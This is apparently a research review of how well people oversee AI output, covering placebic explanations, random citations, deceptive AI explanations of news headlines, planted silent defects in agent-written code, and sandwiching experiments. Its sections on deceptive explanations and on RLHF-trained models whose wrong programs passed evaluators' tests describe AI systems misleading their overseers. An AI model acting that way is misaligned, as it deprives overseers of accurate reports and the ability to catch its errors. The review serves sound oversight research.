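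Comparison with a group that gets no advice shows how much harm the wrong advice does, but not whether doctors were reasonable to follow it. To test that, another group should get the same advice with a truthful statement of its accuracy, such as "the system is right in about 70% of these cases". Suppose uninformed radiologists accept 80% of both right and wrong suggestions. If informed radiologists accept 60% of both, the uninformed group had been relying on a mistaken belief about the AI's accuracy, and correcting it changed their overall willingness to accept suggestions (c) but not their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones (d'). If informed radiologists accept 80% of right suggestions and 50% of wrong ones, the statement made them check the suggestions, and they were already able to detect errors.

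If radiologists who were told the truth about the AI still accept 80% of both its correct and its wrong suggestions, the researcher also needs the group without advice. Following an AI that is right 70% of the time makes sense for radiologists who score 50% alone and can't tell which suggestions are wrong, but it is hard to defend for those who score 75% alone. The informed group is therefore the better single test of whether doctors were following a false belief, but the researcher needs both groups to show whether they relied on the AI too much.

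Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the effect of telling physicians how accurate an AI is in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

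A benchmark score does not accurately describe advice that the researchers have altered in half the cases. The traffic light also makes the result harder to interpret. Its colour came from the average rating of three other language models, so physicians could have improved either by checking the recommendations it marked as doubtful or by deferring to it instead of to ChatGPT. A third group shown random colours would help distinguish these explanations, because physicians who deferred to the lights would then reject right and wrong recommendations equally often.

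## Explanations and citations without content

Researchers can keep an AI system's answers the same and make only the justifications worse. An empty explanation, which psychologists call "placebic", has the form of a reason but tells people nothing new. A random citation links to a page unrelated to the answer. A deceptive explanation argues for a false claim. If people accept an answer as readily with a worthless justification as with a good one, the content of the justification isn't persuading them.

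### An empty reason at a photocopier

The idea comes from an experiment without computers, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a university library's copying machine in New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

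| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Big | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Langer and colleagues conclude that people follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given any reason, and attend to the content of the reason only when agreeing would inconvenience them.

People often cite the first row without the second, where the empty reason made no difference. Even the first row is weak evidence, because the effect amounts to a difference of five people. The published significance test combines the two groups that heard a reason and compares them with the group that heard none. An exact test comparing only the empty-reason group with the no-reason group gives a p-value of about 0.08. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis.

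The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses these problems in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). With both sizes of favour combined, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given an empty reason and 62.5% when given a real one. The empty reason's effect of 12.5 percentage points has a standard error of 11 points.

Folkes's partial replication, reported in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), did not produce the same result. People were less willing to step aside for someone who didn't want to wait than for someone who felt really sick, so they were listening to the reason. Gelman quotes the original team's reply that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". That is reasonable, but it can't be used to predict how people will treat an AI system's explanation.

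### A recommendation to eat salad

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, moved the experiment to a phone app. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. She liked salad least and preferred to eat something else if it didn't affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. No algorithm generated the recommendations, which were the same for all participants.

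Ten people saw no explanations. Ten were given empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten read that the app used the details to calculate her calorie and nutritional needs, and also saw the system's level of certainty for each recommendation.

| | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
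| Strongly agreed | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The first two rows measure stated trust, and the third measures behaviour. None of them measures accuracy, because the salad was not clearly right or wrong for the mother. The four people who chose it after an empty explanation described deferring to the algorithm, saying they had put its recommendation above her preferences.

With ten people per group, the difference between none and four could be due to chance (p is about 0.09). The empty explanations also had some content. In one, people read that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. That reason is worthless, but the claim about the result is relevant to a mother who would eat salad if it made enough difference.

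### Citations to unrelated pages

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), about 300 people each asked a chatbot ten questions on any subject and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and were at most three sentences long. Each person saw either no citations, one per answer or five per answer. Among those who saw citations, some got ones from a web search on the answer, and others got ones picked at random from searches on earlier participants' questions. The citations appeared only as numbers, and people had to hover over a number to see the web address.

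Answers with citations got higher trust ratings than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. They checked citations in only 193 (about 10%) of the 1,976 answers that had them, although 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least once.

In Ding and colleagues' direct comparison, which covers only answers that people checked, random citations did not raise trust. Answers with random citations got an average rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference well within chance. Ding and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that even random citations raised trust.

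People also gave lower ratings to answers they had checked. Checking may have lowered their trust, but Ding and colleagues think it more likely that people checked answers they already doubted. It is unclear why people trusted answers with random citations less overall, since they left nine answers in ten unchecked. Perhaps one irrelevant link made them suspicious of later answers. The test of the number of citations somewhat overstates the certainty of its result, because it treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten.

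All of these results concern stated trust. Nobody recorded whether the chatbot's answers were right, so the experiment can't show whether checking helped anyone reject a wrong one. An answer with a random citation is poorly supported but may still be correct. Outside the laboratory, a bad citation often signals a bad answer, but here the researchers assigned the citations at random.

### False explanations of news headlines

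*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured what people believed instead of how much they trusted the AI. Each of 589 Americans rated 20 true or false news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system called the headline true or false, and the person could revise the rating. The system was wrong about half the time.

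In the 2024 preprint *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, 289 people saw only this label and 300 also saw an explanation. The language model GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing sentences such as "This is false because". Another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements. The table gives average ratings after the feedback, calculated from the published regression.

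| AI feedback | False headlines | True headlines | False trivia | True trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 | 2.29 | 3.81 |
| Correct label, honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.27 | 3.90 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 | 3.48 | 2.43 |
| Wrong label, deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | 3.47 | 2.25 |

The label had the larger effect. A wrong label instead of a correct one raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Deceptive explanations moved belief about 0.25 points further in each case. That was enough to make people believe false headlines slightly more than true ones. (The paper's text gives the two effects on true headlines as −1.72 and −0.72, but these are interaction terms in the regression, which have to be added to other terms to get the change in belief.)

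A bare label contains nothing to evaluate, so people who moved towards it were deferring to the AI system or anchoring on its answer. People who said they trusted AI more were more influenced by wrong labels, but the extra effect of adding a deceptive explanation did not detectably depend on trust. This suggests that the content of the explanations persuaded people, not just their source.

Danry and colleagues also looked at explanations that were logically invalid, meaning that the label wouldn't follow even if the explanation were true. These are the closest their experiment comes to empty explanations. For false headlines, the average rating was about 2.6 with a valid deceptive explanation and 2.35 with an invalid one, roughly the same as with a wrong label alone. For true headlines, validity made no difference. People therefore noticed some bad arguments, but not consistently. (The comparison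 is rough, because the text says that this analysis leaves out people who saw only labels, while the table lists all 11,780 ratings.)

For trivia, deceptive explanations had no reliable effect beyond that of the label alone. At least one trivia item was also faulty. The researchers counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and the "deceptive" explanation they gave people correctly said that it is bright orange.

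According to the paper's title, deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones. On average, people moved their headline ratings by 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one. People were already more right than wrong, so they had more room to move towards the wrong answer, which may explain part of the difference. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing* (2022) reports a smaller experiment with 128 people, in which honest explanations raised accuracy by about 24 percentage points on average and deceptive ones lowered it by about the same amount. Accuracy and stated trust were about the same whether people thought the explanations came from an AI or a human fact-checker.

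### What to compare an explanation with

Researchers usually test an explanation by comparing it with no explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), for example, one group worked without AI, another saw recommendations from a simulated AI, and a third saw the same recommendations with explanations.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, call comparisons between explanations and no explanation flawed. An explanation adds information, but it also adds text, takes time to read and can make a system look more competent. If people trust the system more with an explanation than without one, any of these could be the reason. An empty explanation removes the information but keeps the other factors. Eiband and colleagues also recommend it as a baseline, though not necessarily as the only one.

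Shymanski and colleagues tested the idea with chess puzzles. An assistant showed people the best move with no explanation, an empty one ("This move is the most advantageous") or a useful one ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). People then solved new puzzles without help. Those who had seen useful explanations scored higher than those who had seen empty ones, but satisfaction did not differ between any of the groups. The researchers had expected empty explanations to please people more than no explanation. They suspect the pop-up messages annoyed people, since the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

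*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) repeated the comparison with 189 people who had to choose the best age to claim an American state pension. People were equally satisfied with empty and useful explanations, but those who had seen useful ones made smaller errors in a later test.

The choice of control also changed the result. Useful explanations reduced errors significantly compared with empty ones (p = 0.0025), but not compared with none (p = 0.07). The group with empty explanations had the largest errors, although they were not significantly larger than those of the group with none. The chess scores had the same order. Both experiments measured learning after the assistant was removed, so they are only indirect evidence about whether people accept wrong advice.

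*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used all three conditions with language models as the judges. The models were right in 45.0% of cases without an explanation, 45.8% with an empty one and 47.9% with a real one. These differences could easily be due to chance, and people might react differently.

### When people notice that an explanation is empty

An empty explanation is a good control only if people don't notice that it is empty. Someone who reads that a move is best because it is "the most advantageous" may decide that the system is stupid or hiding something. Suppose 60% of people accept an answer without an explanation, 65% with a real one and 50% with an empty one that annoys them. Compared with the empty explanation, the real one appears to raise acceptance by 15 percentage points, but it raises it by only five compared with no explanation. The sham AI for aneurysm scans, which did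 slight harm, caused the same problem.

Whether this happens probably depends on the explanation. When the favour at the photocopier was big, the empty reason did no better or worse than no reason. The same was true of random citations that people had checked. In these cases, attentive people seem to have ignored the empty justification without punishing it. But a reason that people dislike can do harm. Folkes found that people who gave a selfish reason got less cooperation than people who used the original requests. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Nourani and colleagues in which explanations that contradicted people's expectations made a system seem less accurate.

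The effect of an empty explanation may also depend on who people think gave it. *Beyond Satisfaction*, by Shymanski and colleagues, describes a study by Liu in which empty explanations raised trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had. But it also cites a study by Pias and colleagues in which empty explanations made people agree much more with an AI classifier.

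The best solution is to include two control groups, one with no explanation and one with an empty explanation. Comparing these groups shows whether the empty explanation raises or lowers acceptance, and comparing the empty explanation with the real one shows what the real content adds. The empty explanation should be as long as the real one and appear on the screen in the same way. Researchers should ask participants at the end whether they found the empty explanation odd, since researchers may otherwise mistake participants' irritation for careful checking.

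### What error detection would look like

Even with both controls, researchers need separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers to test whether overseers detect errors. The table shows these rates for four imaginary overseers, with right answers first and wrong ones second. The deceptive explanations accompany only wrong answers and hide the mistake.

| Overseer | Empty explanation | Real explanation | Deceptive explanation |
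|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to the presence of an explanation | 75% / 60% | 75% / 60% | 60% |
| Believes any fluent argument | 75% / 60% | 85% / 72% | 80% |
| Finds mistakes that are visible in the explanation | 75% / 60% | 85% / 35% | 80% |
| Also finds hidden mistakes | 75% / 60% | 85% / 35% | 35% |

All four overseers accept more right than wrong answers even when the explanation is empty, so they must be using their own knowledge or checking the answer itself. To see whether they find errors in explanations, we compare their decisions with empty and real explanations. With real ones, the overseer who believes any fluent argument accepts more answers, right and wrong alike, and d' hardly changes (0.42 to 0.45). The two who find mistakes accept far fewer wrong answers, and their d' rises to about 1.4. The deceptive explanations then distinguish these two from each other, which matters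 if an AI system might conceal its errors.

No experiment in this section had all of these conditions. The closest is *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), which gave high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

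| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Measured by d', the full reasoning helped at least as much. It made people accept many more right answers and slightly more wrong ones, while only the arguments for and against clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers in this sample. Neither conclusion is secure, because each d' has a standard error of about 0.19 even if each person's judgments are independent.

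The experiment also lacked a group that saw an empty explanation. Compared with no argument, an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by five. If an empty argument of the same length had raised both by five, the content of the real argument would have helped people recognise right answers but not catch wrong ones.

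## Hidden faults in AI-written code and answers

People can test AI-written code by running it, but when they see only an argument for an answer, they have to judge whether it is convincing. If researchers record which tests people run, they can often see where the checking went wrong when someone accepts faulty code.

### Six small programs

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to produce six small functions of the kind a gym might use. A coding agent, an AI system that edits program files itself, wrote the code. Participants could read and change the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, and the instructions said these checks covered only basic functionality.

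For each participant, the agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the checks in two, and had a silent defect in two. A silent defect is a fault that the checks miss. The researchers planted all the faults, so everyone who got a silent defect in a given function got the same one.

| Function | Silent defect | Caught | Mean confidence (1 to 5) | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
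| Attendance | Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Waitlist | Keeps the request listed first instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. They couldn't have done this by deferring to the agent, because anyone who hands in its code as soon as it passes the checks gets every silent-defect task wrong. That person could still get the other four tasks right, since a comment beside the failed checks exposed the more obvious faults. A score of four out of six is therefore no evidence that someone found hidden faults.

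The 39% also depends on which faults the researchers chose. With 12 people per function, the true detection rate could be from about 1% to 35% for Conflicts and from 47% to 91% for Billing, but these ranges don't overlap. A researcher who planted six faults like the one in Billing would have concluded that people oversee coding agents fairly well.

### Running tests without finding the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to evaluate it, such as reading the code, rereading the requirements or running their own tests. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the fault.

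The Billing function shows how someone can do a lot of checking and still miss a fault. It was supposed to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds too. Suppose a participant tries three examples:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A charge of 40 and a cancelled charge of 30 | 40 | 40 |
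| A charge of 40 and a refund of 40 | 0 | 40 |

A participant could run the first two tests with dozens of amounts and never see a wrong total. The second test looks careful because it covers a special case in the requirements. Only the third test produces a wrong total, and the participant still has to notice that 40 is wrong.

The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 silent-defect tasks.

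| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required checks, so nearly all of them would pass a test of behavioural oversight. Most failures came from checks that could not have exposed the fault. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code. That can help if they understand what it has tested, but someone who just believes the agent's reply is deferring to it again.

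Participants' programming knowledge also seems to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Confidence, time and effort

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their final solution met all the requirements. Average confidence was between 3.83 and 4.50 for each of the six functions, while detection rates ranged from 8% to 75%. Of the 43 ratings from people who had missed or failed to fix the fault, 34 were 4 or 5. People who had fixed the fault were about as confident, so a programmer's confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was sound.

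Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the fault and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But participants gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a fault may itself make people feel they were thorough.

Time is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but the longer time includes fixing the fault. They did not catch faults more often in functions they spent longer on. The billing function had the highest detection rate and the shortest average time. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish caught faults from missed ones either.

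After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They caught 51% of silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. The share who did some extra checking stayed at about 92%, so the amount of checking can't explain the improvement. Either their checks were better aimed or they interpreted the results better.

Seeing the agent fail may also make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The evidence is weak because only six people supplied those 11 cases. Overall, the detection rate was almost the same before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%).

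### Planted and natural faults

The silent defects were small mistakes in otherwise correct code, and faults that arise naturally may be different. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students who described programming tasks to an AI model and received its code. If the code failed hidden tests, the students got it unchanged. If it passed, the system first asked the same model to insert a realistic bug.

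When the bug was planted, students more often edited the code directly and were more likely to succeed on their next attempt. With natural bugs, they more often rewrote their instructions to the model. They saw the failed tests in both cases, so the experiment measured how well they repaired bugs, not whether they noticed them. Still, the results suggest that planted bugs are closer to correct code and easier to fix. Natural bugs often came from a student's unclear or mistaken instructions. Someone who has misunderstood a task may also fail to see that the resulting code is wrong, and researchers can't easily reproduce this by planting a bug.

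*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) gives a small example of natural faults going unnoticed. In 14 coding sessions, only two participants caught security problems that nobody had mentioned to them. One noticed that any user could edit another user's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns.

### The same model before and after training

An earlier experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), examined natural faults that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had made harder to spot. In RLHF, developers train a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve of. The experiment used small models that are now long out of date.

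Evaluators judged answers from each model before and after this training, without knowing which version had written them. For reading questions, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's choice between two answers, and could see its argument and the full text. For programming problems, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The reading model had two trained versions, one based on general preferences between chatbot replies and the other on judgments of arguments about similar questions.

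| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved, so the first two columns show where the extra approvals went. Each extra approval of a wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while each extra approval of a right answer raises the approval rate but lowers the error rate. In programming, the two rates rose by almost the same amount, so on balance the extra approvals went to wrong programs. Evaluators became more accepting and also worse at telling right programs from wrong ones, with d' falling by about 0.5.

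The untrained model serves as a comparison advisor. Without it, Wen and colleagues would have known that people accepted up to 70% of the trained reading model's wrong answers, but not whether its arguments were unusually persuasive or people would have accepted wrong answers from any model. The untrained model answered the same questions with about the same accuracy, so the always-accept benchmark was about the same for both. The researchers also compared acceptance of wrong answers on only the questions that both versions got wrong. Each question had two options, so both versions had chosen the same wrong answer and differed only in their arguments.

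In a further comparison, models trained on correctness instead of approval became more accurate, and acceptance of their wrong answers rose much less. Extra training alone is therefore unlikely to have made the approval-trained models' wrong answers more convincing.

Effort was again a poor guide to accuracy. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the evaluator's first test, while some from the trained model passed all the evaluator's tests. Training had rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which were similar to the tests evaluators tended to write.

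### What later work found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training code. It cut the stories so short that the model could not answer about 86–88% of the reading questions. It also cut short about a third of the programming problems. The reward model, which scored answers during training, was not given the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether the answer was right.

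When they reran the original training for one reading setting, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. Its choice therefore carried almost no information, which made it in effect a random advisor with persuasive arguments. They then restored the text missing from the stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model but left the stories cut, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore also depended partly on the model.

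Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands as a comparison between those particular models. The larger claim that standard training produces models like these is now doubtful. The original team told the critics that they had left the information out deliberately, to imitate evaluators who can't check everything, but their paper had not mentioned this.

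### Why overseers need to see correct code too

An overseer who calls everything faulty will catch every fault. As Peh and colleagues put it, a test that counts only caught errors "rewards suspicion". They recommend including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and also scoring how often people wrongly change the true ones.

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight AI-written data analyses, each of which had at least one. Participants could earn a bonus and knew that the AI often made mistakes, but they still missed serious flaws. When the researchers set out the AI's method in clear steps, eight of nine people noticed that it had tested only one price instead of a range, compared with five of ten before. The steps may have made that flaw easier to see, or just given people more to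 criticise. Some of the participants' criticisms were wrong, but the study included no sound analyses to show how often they objected to good work.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did include correct code. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. Eighty-six programmers judged AI-written assertions for 26 functions, with a correct and an incorrect version for each function. The errors were the AI models' own. Programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones. These rates give a d' of about 0.6 and a c of about −0.3, which indicates a tendency to accept. The programmers' confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

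The results for individual functions show how misleading the catch rate can be.

| Function | Incorrect assertion caught | Correct assertion rejected |
|---|---|---|
| match_parens | 82% | 82% |
| any_int | 75% | 18% |
| has_close_elements | 18% | 23% |
| common | 10% | 8% |

Programmers caught the highest share of errors on match_parens, but they did so by rejecting both of its assertions, unable to tell the correct one from the incorrect one. They were much better at telling the assertions apart on any_int, although they caught a slightly lower share of errors there. Each figure is based on only about 14 answers, and the researchers picked most of these functions for their extreme results, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

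The experiment also gives cleaner evidence about time, because participants only had to judge the assertions. They took 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted it. Suspicion may still explain some of the extra time. In a follow-up study in which programmers thought aloud, they mostly used counterexamples to confirm a fault they already suspected.

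False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong, so about 35% of the rejections were mistaken. If only 100 in 1,000 were wrong, the same programmers would reject about 235 of the 900 correct assertions and 49 of the 100 incorrect ones. About 83% of their rejections would be mistaken, and their colleagues might reasonably start to ignore them.

One possible safeguard is to count a catch only if the overseer identifies the right fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is not enough, although its overseers were AI models. Five models checked restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. They caught 99–100% of the errors and named the right requirement in 98% of those catches. But one model also rejected 58% of correct recommendations, and this rose to 96% as the recommendations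 came with more detailed accounts of the checks supposedly behind them. That model would be useless as a filter, even though it could find real errors.

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had to fix a fault to be credited with catching it, so general suspicion was not enough. The experiment included 72 tasks with correct code, but Dissanayake and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for them. That rate would help to explain why participants improved in the second half. One participant said the first-half results had made them think the questions might contain a trap. If participants also began to "repair" correct code, part of the improvement came from suspicion.

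Researchers need enough correct code to measure false-alarm rates precisely. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI code reviewers, used 35 correct patches and reports that its false-alarm estimates are imprecise. With 35 patches, a measured rate of 20% would be compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 36%.

Researchers also need to be sure that the code they treat as correct is correct. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), which also studied AI reviewers, estimated the share of rejections that hit correct code, assuming that one program in ten was faulty. The estimate was 34.7% using its adjudicated rates and 59.2% using its audited labels. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI reviewer flagged 20 of 150 programs that had passed hidden tests. The paper does not call these false alarms because the tests may not cover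 everything the programs do. The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* had also passed their checks.

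## Sandwiching: non-experts working with an unreliable assistant

People with no medical training who ask an AI model for health advice can't test the answer as a programmer can test code, and they may not recognise good advice. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, used this example to pose a general problem. GPT-3, then a leading language model, was trained on far more medical text than most people ever read, yet it tended to answer like a random internet user. Cotra asked how people could get a model's best advice when its training covered more than they knew, and how they could tell that they had got it.

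Cotra's proposed test, sandwiching, uses one group of people who are less capable than the model at a task and another who are more capable. The less capable group has to reach the judgments that the more capable group would make. For example, people who can't code might try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could, or people who barely know French might supervise translations into it. They could split the problem among many people, or have other models explain technical terms. In the comments on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, one commenter stated a strict rule that experts should contribute nothing to the training, not even data. Cotra endorsed the rule and agreed with the commenter that a major danger was work that looks good to its human supervisors but isn't.

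Sandwiching partly solves the problem of interpreting oversight scores. Using non-experts reduces the share of correct answers that come from participants' own knowledge, and the experts establish which answers are correct. But a non-expert who accepts everything the model says will still score as well as the model does.

Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model that writes software requirements, and an expert who took no part in the writing evaluates the result.

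### The first test

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They simplified Cotra's proposal by letting participants only chat with the model, not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys in place of experts.

They used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests whether people have understood a story of about 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. (One of the commenters on Cotra's post had suggested creating non-experts in this way, by giving capable people too little time.)

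Five people worked on each task. Each answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. They could question the model however they liked, and could clear the conversation to see whether it would repeat a claim. The instructions for QuALITY warned them that the model would get less than three quarters of the questions right if they just asked it for the answer.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
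|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result and 18 to 28 points higher than people alone. The comparison with the model is somewhat imprecise because the model was tested on the full question sets and the people on samples of 100 questions, which can easily be several points easier or harder than the full sets.

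The figures for people also exclude one participant from each task. Working alone, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other scored 89% on QuALITY, well above the other participants and the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can provide. They thought the two were probably unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, though they couldn't rule out cheating. With them included, the averages for people alone would have been 62.6% and 56.7%. The gain from the model would probably have been smaller, since someone who scores 84% alone has little room to improve.

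Participants saw the correct answer after each question, whereas in the problem that sandwiching is supposed to imitate, nobody can tell the overseer whether a decision was right. The feedback gave participants a chance to learn where the model tended to fail. Those working on MMLU came to trust its statements of fact and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. But the feedback doesn't seem to have mattered much, because accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average from the first half of the assisted questions to the second. Participants may have learned most of what they could from the first few questions.

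Bowman and colleagues list six limits of their experiment, including the exclusions and the feedback. Three others are that real oversight rarely involves clear multiple-choice questions, that the model had probably seen many similar questions in training, and that it may have had useful knowledge that direct questions did not elicit. The last is that participants were sometimes confident in wrong answers. Average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY, a larger increase than in accuracy. When the four participants' combined confidence in an answer reached its maximum of 99%, the answer was wrong 19% of the time on MMLU and 12% on QuALITY.

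One of the published conversations shows how a careful participant could be misled. The participant had to say which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. They opened three separate conversations, asking about the experiment in general and then whether particular styles had produced the most. The model wrongly answered that authoritarian leadership had not, and the participant chose democratic leadership. The model had first named democratic leadership as the most productive and later ranked a "participative" style above it, but a non-expert who noticed this inconsistency still wouldn't know which answer was right.

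Participants worked either alone or with the ordinary model. The experiment had no control advisor, such as an assistant that gave random answers or argued for wrong ones.

### Longer conversations, fewer right answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations from this experiment and from a replication by the same team, and counted how many messages participants sent the model before answering.

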